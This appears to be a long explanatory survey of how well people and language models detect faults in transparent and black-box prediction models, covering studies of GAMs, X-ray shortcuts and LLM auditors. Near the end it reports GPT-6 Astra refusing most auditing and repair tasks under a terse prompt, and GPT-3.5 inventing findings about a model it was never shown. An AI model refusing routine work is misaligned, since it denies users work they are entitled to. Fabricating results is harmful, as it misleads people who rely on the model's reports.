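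Holstege and colleagues tested a method for auditors who have no data on students' backgrounds. Their program repeatedly splits the students into groups, each time dividing the group in which the high-risk rating varies most. For 2014 it produced three groups. In one, with 35,042 students, the formula rated 50% high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. An estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17%. The method is useful for finding where to look, but in DUO's case it mostly recovered a pattern already visible in the points table, that vocational students living near their parents score high. Estimating the students' backgrounds still required figures from Statistics Netherlands.

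Knowing every proxy in the formula would not have revealed the full harm, because staff chose by hand whom to check after the formula had ranked the students. They chose students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Among students the formula had already rated high risk, the ratio was 5.5. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice in individual officials and pointed to the working instructions as a possible cause. These excluded student houses from visits and directed attention to students registered with relatives or close to their parents, so distance counted a second time. The government later announced €61 million in compensation. It is still unknown whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often than others, because DUO checked them so much more and the random samples were too small.

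## Do people notice a model's faults when they can see all of it?

For more than ten years, as far as the record shows, nobody warned DUO that its three published criteria were biased. People can read a formula without noticing what is wrong with it. Researchers can measure how often people do notice by giving them a model with a known fault and watching how they react, but few have tried. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite a review of 512 articles on methods for making models understandable. Almost 60% contained no evaluation, and only 8% included the views of experts in the relevant field.

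### Pricing apartments

The best-known experiments are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, some participants also got a version with two inputs and others got one with eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

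In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then priced 12 more. The last two were meant to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, even though copying the model would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. That apartment was invented and had no true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people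 who saw the weights made worse estimates than people who didn't, and people with no model made the best ones.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they were introduced to the model, and this time seeing the weights did no harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. The first is that the displayed numbers may distract people from how odd the apartment is. The second is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, so those who understood the formula had just written down a price that was too high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, dropped the guessing step and showed half of the participants a red warning that the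 mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups moved further from the model's prices, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

The finding is solid, since it appeared in three large experiments with preregistered hypotheses. The explanation is less certain. Two weights are probably too few to overwhelm people, who may instead see the formula and assume that someone worked out the price properly. The warning would help in either case, because it shows people where to look.

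These participants were also members of the public pricing one apartment after another, which is a different job from checking a model before anyone uses it. The researchers checked the model themselves, and the visible weights helped them. They saw that it put a very high value on bathrooms and used this to design the trap apartments, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

### More reasons, more trust

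Recent experiments on people who use a model's advice have mostly had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw how each type of data had contributed to a piece of advice followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Such a display can still raise average accuracy when the model is usually right, because people follow its advice more often.

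Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people notice faults. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a more direct test. Participants get a model of bike rentals trained on only part of the data and pick, from six ranges of an input, the one where the model makes large errors.

When a model is unfair, following its predictions more readily does harm. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants made eight predictions with help from a model that relied heavily on facts such as race and family income. The two groups given the most explanatory information were the most likely to call the model fair and the least likely to spot its unfairness. Only three participants showed even a partial understanding of which facts drove the predictions.

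Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received a biased model's advice and explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations were post-hoc and covered single predictions, so the result applies less directly to a model that doctors can read in full.

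People can also react too strongly to a fault they do see. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether a case has certain named features, then uses those predictions to choose a label. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), each visible mistake about a feature multiplied participants' odds of accepting a correct label by 0.72. If 80% of people would accept a correct label when the model makes no feature mistakes, about 60% would accept it after three. In an exploratory analysis, the effect disappeared when participants could correct the features.

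### Data scientists and the spike at 38

People who build models are a better comparison for the pneumonia project. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used the graphs of a GAM, and five used SHAP explanations of a black-box model. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that led participants to each one. They credited participants with noticing a fault if they seemed confused or suspicious, or wanted to test further.

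| What was wrong | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Average age, 38, filled in for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, for use on people today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

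Most participants caught the last two problems, which are standard worries in their profession. They caught the four faults hidden in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44. The filled-in ages, the same kind of fault that Chen and colleagues found in intensive care records, produced a tall spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant looking at the GAM's graph of age said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

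Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw some charts with the input names shuffled, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly more likely to express suspicion about it or to rate it unready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the model was ready.

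Only 1.9% of respondents accurately explained what the score axis on the curve for a single input meant, and nearly half showed no understanding of it. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users. The GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP users, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were shuffled. Respondents with more machine learning experience were also less willing to use the model. The survey had no real consequences, so some people may have approved a model that they would have checked more carefully at work. Nori and Caruana, who co-authored the study, helped create the GAM software, so the unflattering results about GAM graphs did not come from a competitor.

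### Twelve doctors and eight curves

Doctors have the medical knowledge that data scientists lack, but they may find the graphs harder to read. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 doctors at a German university hospital. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and chose eight of its 68 terms, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then answered questions about each term's graph.

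After ten minutes of instruction, the doctors correctly judged 83% of the true-or-false statements about the graphs. Specialists scored 89% and trainees 78%. Guessing would give 50%, so if each doctor either knew an answer or guessed, they knew roughly two-thirds of the answers, which is a good result for so little instruction.

Hegselmann and colleagues also asked the 12 doctors whether each of eight terms, four sensible and four questionable, should stay in the model. The doctors' agreement scored 0.01, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the doctors could mostly describe a graph, but whether a questionable term stayed in the model depended on which doctor was judging it. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some kept many terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs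 that matched what they knew.

The exercise was a simulation, so nobody's decision affected a patient. The doctors also had no error bars or chart of how many patients lie at each point on the curve, both of which real reviewers would have.

### Four hours with a real model

The same hospital later carried out a real review. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours reviewing all 85 terms of an EBM (80 curves and five pair terms). They had agreed beforehand on four reasons for objecting to a term.

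They found a problem with 33 of the 85 terms and removed 18. Ten of the removed terms were impossible to interpret, six reflected quirks in how the hospital produced its data, and six contradicted medical knowledge (some had more than one problem). They removed all five pair terms because nobody could say what the terms meant for a patient, which fits Koike's complaint about such terms. One removed curve raised the risk for patients with a middling share of red cells in their blood and lowered it for patients with slightly less, though a smaller share should mean a higher risk.

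The reviewers' best discovery came from a curve that showed a lower risk at certain long blood-clotting times. They looked at how the clotting test's values were distributed, realised that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, and removed all five curves based on the test. As with the asthma rule, the pattern was real in the old records but unreliable for predicting future patients' risk, and the reviewers needed local knowledge to see this.

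Hegselmann and colleagues report that the review improved performance on held-back data, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which, for rare outcomes, is higher when a model raises fewer false alarms.

| Model | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Best 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
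| Those 80 plus five pair terms (the model reviewed) | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.665 | 0.123 |

The final model did better on both measures than the 85-term model that the reviewers read. But a model with the 80 curves alone already had an AUC of 0.681, so dropping the pair terms could account for the whole gain. Removing 13 of the curves as well left the AUC about the same and may have lowered precision slightly. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The doctors deleted 18 terms with almost no loss of accuracy, but the study did not test whether this would make patients safer.

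The reviewers said their judgements were uncertain. Nearly every curve had something odd in it, so they excluded a curve only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, and they expected another team would have chosen differently. They noticed that they sometimes made up explanations without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they tended to assume the model had found something real, though these curves most need checking. They kept a curve for age with an unexplained peak at 60. They found no term that encoded unfair differences in care, but curves that look harmless one at a time can still add up to bias, as they did in Amsterdam's model.

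Scientists in other fields invent explanations too. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM trained to find a type of storm cloud in satellite images. Its brightness curve had an unexpected spike, which the researchers first attributed to shadows cast by the clouds. When they checked the images, they found that the spike had a different cause.

### What happens at 4,456 terms

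The Münster review took just under three minutes per term. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 has 4,456 terms, so reviewing it at that speed would take about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each. They did not try to read the whole model, and they acknowledge that experts can't carefully examine every term of a model that size.

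Instead, they sorted the terms by how much each one raised a patient's risk, and showed the top six for three patients. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning within 30 days, the two largest contributions came from having 40 earlier hospital stays and having 19 of them in the past year. The other four came from more recent stays and large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A doctor could quickly understand this patient's situation from the list.

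But the six terms account for less of the prediction than they seem to. Together they add 1.49 to the patient's log-odds, which raises the risk from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to about 30%. The rest of the increase, to 93%, comes from thousands of terms that the reader doesn't see. Caruana and colleagues note that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still many more than six.

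Sorting terms by importance also makes the kind of fault that matters most here harder to notice. Suppose a term wrongly subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of patients with a rare condition, which one person in 500 has. It would cut a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 3.9%. Averaged over everyone, the shift is only 0.002, so a term that moves every patient by 0.05, up or down, would rank far above it. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several rankings, including one by the largest effect a term can have on any single patient, which would bring the rare term nearer to the top.

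Another solution is to shrink the model before anyone reads it, as the Münster team did by keeping 80 of 1,423 possible curves. Reviewers can then read the whole model, but Hegselmann and colleagues warn that the selection may have dropped important confounders, which the reviewers had no chance to notice. In their 2020 study, cutting the inputs from 714 to 34 also lowered the AUC from 0.872 to 0.851. Developers can instead divide the full model among several readers, or give it to language models, which don't get tired, but then no single reader has seen the whole model.

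### Why the asthma rule stood out

The pneumonia researchers did better at noticing a fault than most people in these studies. The asthma rule was short and in the doctors' own field, and the researchers were checking a model that might send patients home. These three things probably helped to different degrees.

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death is a sentence, so it has no axis to misread. Hardly any of Kaur and colleagues' respondents could explain the axis on a curve. But brevity can't be enough for people to notice a fault, because the apartment formula with two weights and DUO's criteria were just as short. Someone also had to pick the asthma rule out of at least 90 that the program produced.

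The doctors firmly expected asthma to make pneumonia worse because of their medical knowledge. A reader has no such expectation about how much a patient's carbon dioxide varied over the previous day, one of the inputs that defeated the Münster reviewers. But the 12 doctors in the 2020 study agreed on almost nothing, even though they were also reading about their own field. Expertise can even make a bad pattern look acceptable, because an expert can usually think of a reason for it. The pneumonia doctors did this when they said the asthma pattern was probably real. They didn't accept the pattern as harmless because the project team then asked how it would affect patients sent home.

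Of the three, the reader's purpose therefore looks the most important. The apartment researchers found the bathroom problem because they were looking for a weakness, while participants who saw the same weight were trying to price a home. Kaur and colleagues asked their data scientists directly about age and income but did not tell them that anything might be wrong, and seven of the 11 accepted the spike at 38. None of these studies compared readers who expected a faulty model with readers who didn't, so they don't establish whether purpose matters most.

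## Could the same faults be found without opening the model?

ProPublica's count of COMPAS errors was an outside audit. Other outside audits have exposed some of the most serious faults on record, but the researchers who ran them began with a particular question.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial scores to pick patients for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined whether one of the most widely used scores treated Black and white patients alike. They could check because they had both the scores and the medical records of patients at a large academic hospital.

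Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

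The fault was in the target variable, medical costs, which the score predicted accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the following year and white patients cost $4,995. Race was not an input, but health care spending was about $1,800 a year lower for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same number of illnesses, so a model that predicts spending correctly will rank the Black patient lower.

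Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients with other targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in a year. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a target that combined cost with illness reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

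Doctors who saw the score when deciding whom to enrol corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the score and ignored race. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that outside audits can document a disparity but usually leave researchers guessing at its cause. They could explain this disparity without the weights because they knew the model's inputs and target. The weights would probably have reassured a reader, since adding expected cost for kidney failure or a recent hospital stay looks sensible and is correct in a good cost model. The clue was the word "cost" in the model's description, much as the five-year limit was in the liver score.

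Once somebody knows to compare targets, the check takes little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of three possible targets using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Networks that read X-rays usually take an image of about 50,000 pixels as input, so they have no list of named inputs for a doctor to review. Developers had tested these networks on held-back images from the hospitals that supplied the training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) noted in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that nobody had checked whether the networks also worked at other hospitals.

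Researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They trained one network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and used the Indiana images as the outside test.

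| What ranked the X-rays | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| The network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| The network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| The hospital's name, ignoring the image | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The last row of the table explains the first. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so anyone who knows which hospital each image came from can rank most pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues added this comparison only after an external review of their analysis.

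They also trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH images. It relied heavily on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images.

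To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

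The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, became suspicious of several published networks because of how their developers had collected the images. The positive images came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and on negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on images from Spanish hospitals.

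Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

They also warn that testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works there too. If men are more likely to test positive everywhere, a network can use the patient's sex at every hospital without recognising the disease. Detectors built to find particular shortcuts can miss others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for differences in sharpness and contrast, which found both in one COVID-19 dataset and neither in three others, but would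 not have found a metal token.

### Explanations of unknown patterns

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explanation methods before hospitals adopt a model. But they already suspected the image sources when they looked at their heat maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the user has no such suspicion.

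They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a false signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class of training images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to a clean image switched the network's answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time. Then they applied three kinds of post-hoc explanation: heat maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names in advance.

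When the researchers knew about a tag or stripes and tested for them, heat maps and TCAV usually showed that the network relied on them. Neither method worked well for the blur. When the researchers used only clean images, as someone unaware of the tag, stripes or blur would, no method reliably exposed the fault. Heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for networks that did not rely on it.

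On clean images, heat maps did slightly better than the conclusion implies. For hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods gave quite different pictures for the faulty network and the sound one, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. But a hospital that has bought one network has no sound copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They warned some participants that the model might rely on false signals. The table gives the median answers for the faulty model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

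| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only people who had been warned of a fault and given TCAV rejected the model. A warning did not help people who saw no explanation. So expecting a fault seems to help only when people also have a tool that can test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure explanations and reached a milder conclusion, that some may reveal unknown patterns.

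### GPT-4 and the pneumonia graphs

Language models can now do some of the reading and testing. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the graphs of an EBM trained on the 1980s pneumonia records. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they gave it one graph at a time, as a list of intervals and heights, and told it to watch for anything abnormal.

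GPT-4 pointed out that the graph for albumin, a blood protein, included impossible negative values. It flagged a fall in risk at heart rates of 170 to 200 and suggested that there might be too few patients in that range. It also flagged a fall in risk once creatinine passed about 5 and suggested that the sickest patients might get more aggressive care. Researchers proposed much the same explanation for the creatinine hump in the Boston intensive care records.

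Some of its answers were less useful. Its list of the six most surprising inputs left out asthma but included blood pressure, because risk fell as pressure rose. Doctors expect this in pneumonia, where low pressure is a danger sign.

GPT-4 also misread the scale. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it read the correct value from the age curve, 0.29, but converted it directly to a 57.2% chance of death. Lengerich and colleagues accept this answer as correct, but the value should first have been added to the model's baseline. With the baseline of about −2.2 from the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk would be about 13%, which is far more plausible for records in which 11% of patients died.

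GPT-3.5, an older language model, did worse. Lengerich and colleagues asked it what was surprising in a pneumonia model without giving it the model, and it invented five surprises, with ratings and plausible explanations. One was that smokers died less often than non-smokers. Given the same request, GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

The pneumonia records are private, but researchers have published papers about models trained on them, and GPT-4's training data may have included those papers. A fairer test would use faults that nobody has written about.

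### GPT-6 Astra and 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test in November 2026. They used the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network to predict death within six months, and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency. These eight models were about equally accurate. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of each:

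- one that subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of a particular group, such as women with a certain kind of vision loss
- one that reversed the effect of an established risk factor
- one that added or subtracted 1.0 above an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code and get a model's predictions for any patients it made up, but not see inside it. The prompt explained the 25 inputs and asked for a formula that copied the model, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, without mentioning planted flaws. A program checked the answers against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They also wrote an ordinary script to look for the same three kinds of flaw.

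| Planted flaw | Found by GPT-6 Astra | Found by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Arbitrary step | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and put it first on its list in 68 of them. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The script's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because its developers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of ten established risk factors.

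The copies also matched the models closely, reproducing on average 97.6% of the variation in their log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that an analyst fitted. But the copies typically had 128 terms, so few doctors would read one. A close copy can also leave out a serious fault. For example, if a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.2, a copy that missed only a −1.0 shift for 3% of patients would still reproduce about 98% of the variation.

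The lists of problems were much less reliable than the first item on them. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to pass the test, such as a step of 0.1 in an EBM's age curve. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

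GPT-6 Astra also reported more problems per run in the clean models (17.3 on average) than in the faulty ones (10.0). It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem on the list was not in the model. This matters because most models that a regulator checks may have no large flaw. If 10 models in 100 had one, GPT-6 Astra would, at these rates, return a list for nearly 90 of the 100, and only about nine of the lists would begin with a large flaw. The size of each reported problem would then need checking, which a program can do.

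The unexpected relationships were the weakest findings. Liu and Yang tested 601 of them on patients who had joined the trial later, and 11% held up, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A simple statistical search of the training data did better, at 28%, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Among relationships that passed the same check on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the search's held up. Flexible models learn noise along with real patterns, so an accurate description of the model includes both.

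### Access to the weights

In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) examined whether an auditor needs the model file. They trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in some of them. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra could read a network of 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did as well when the calculator returned only predictions as when the weights were also available.

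One network had learned from records in which Liu and Yang had lowered the risk of women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra, using the calculator, identified this group in all six runs. A script that searched combinations of facts found it in less than a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

The results also depended on the instructions. With a one-line instruction and no tools, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. Adding a paragraph that told it to choose a sensible interpretation and continue eliminated the refusals.

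This result weakens the case for making companies hand over model files more than it weakens the case for readable models. The weights of a neural network aren't readable, so the study doesn't compare a black box with a formula that a doctor can follow. It suggests that a vendor could allow a thorough audit without revealing its formula, if the auditor can make unlimited queries. Liu and Yang mention another group's study in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights.

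Choosing the questions also helps. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a much older model, to work out hidden programs, languages and equations. Given random examples, it stopped improving after about 10, even when it had 100, but it kept improving when it chose its own queries. The researchers who studied COMPAS had only a table of past scores, so they could not test how changing one answer would affect a score.

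Repairing the model was the step that needed its weights, and it went worst. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to raise the log-odds of the women farmers by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the calculator, it raised them by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. In a GAM with a term for that group, an editor could make the requested change by adjusting only that term.

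### Would an outside test have caught the asthma pattern?

An auditor can search the pneumonia model from outside without trying all 70 trillion combinations of low and high values for its 46 inputs. They can use partial dependence to test one input at a time, comparing the average predictions at a low and a high value across all 14,199 records. That takes about 1.3 million predictions, which is little work for a computer, and produces a list of 46 average effects. A doctor reading the list could have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk, without having suspected it beforehand.

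But the asthma effect was small. In the version of the pneumonia model that Wang and colleagues edited, the asthma term was only −0.2 on the log-odds scale. The flaws that Liu and Yang planted in groups and steps shifted the log-odds by 1.0, enough to cut a 21.5% risk of death to 9%.

The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was of the same kind, and it missed it in all three runs. The flaw was in a logistic regression, where the effect of visuospatial disorder, which is difficulty judging where things are, had been reversed. The sound model added 0.29 to the log-odds of patients with the disorder, and the faulty copy subtracted 0.29. In a printed copy, the flaw would have been a minus sign in front of one weight. A single miss can't show how often small reversals go unnoticed, and the script caught this one with its list of risk factors. Still, it is the planted flaw most like the asthma rule,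 and a stroke doctor reading the formula would have had a good chance of seeing it.

The prompt also described the three kinds of problem to look for, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a language model would find without that help. Several faults in real models were of other kinds. The liver score counted only five years of life, and the American health score predicted cost. Simulated patients exposed the liver score's cancer fault, but only after critics thought to compare patients with and without cancer. No queries to the pneumonia model could have shown that its records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because that is a fact about the records.

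The stroke models had 25 inputs with clear names and definitions, but the hospital readmission model had 3,956. Testing those one at a time would produce a list that few people would finish reading. Inputs can also depend on one another. The pneumonia records include a count of each patient's diseases, so an auditor who switches asthma on without raising the count is testing a patient who can't exist. If part of the asthma effect acts through the count, the test would also give the wrong size for that effect.

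Someone also needs access to the model and has to decide to test it. Sarah Meredith could test the liver score only because a critic of the scheme had built a web calculator, and defendants have no such tool for COMPAS. The pneumonia researchers had full access to their own neural network but did not report testing it for asthma.

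## How much accuracy does a transparent model give up?

The pneumonia project rejected its most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could tell how it made its predictions. Whether other developers should do the same depends partly on how much accuracy they would lose, and researchers disagree about how much that is.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and transparency necessarily conflict. Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. In work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. For some of these decisions, the paper suggests banning black boxes when a transparent model performs as well. A weaker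 rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well transparent models perform on the same task.

Rudin also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate. The best example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, including manhole fires, from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and data on cables from the 19th century. On a fixed copy of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read a logistic regression, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions more than changing the method had. A comparison on fixed data leaves out that gain, though a team with a black box can also find some errors in its data.

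Some medical ethicists take the opposite view, that doctors should use whichever model has proved more accurate, because a less accurate one misses more illness. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, and it took trials to show that the theory was wrong. These ethicists still want developers to test a model for one stated task, against usual care, in trials that measure patients' health.

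Other ethicists reply that a slightly less accurate model could still be better for patients if doctors understood it and used it well. The apartment-pricing experiments are evidence against this, because people who saw the formula were no better at using it. Rudin argues that doctors seldom have to choose between accuracy and transparency, because the transparent model is usually just as accurate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much accuracy a transparent model gives up.

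### Many good models

Rudin attributes small gaps to the fact that many different models can fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the idea by considering every model whose error is within a small margin of the best one. If this group is large, it probably contains a simple model as well as complicated ones. For example, if the best age curve has 20 small wiggles and smoothing them out barely changes the error, the smooth curve belongs to the group too.

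*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why many models often perform about equally well on the same data. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and this randomness makes a complicated model more likely to learn chance patterns and then predict poorly for new patients. Developers respond by choosing simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

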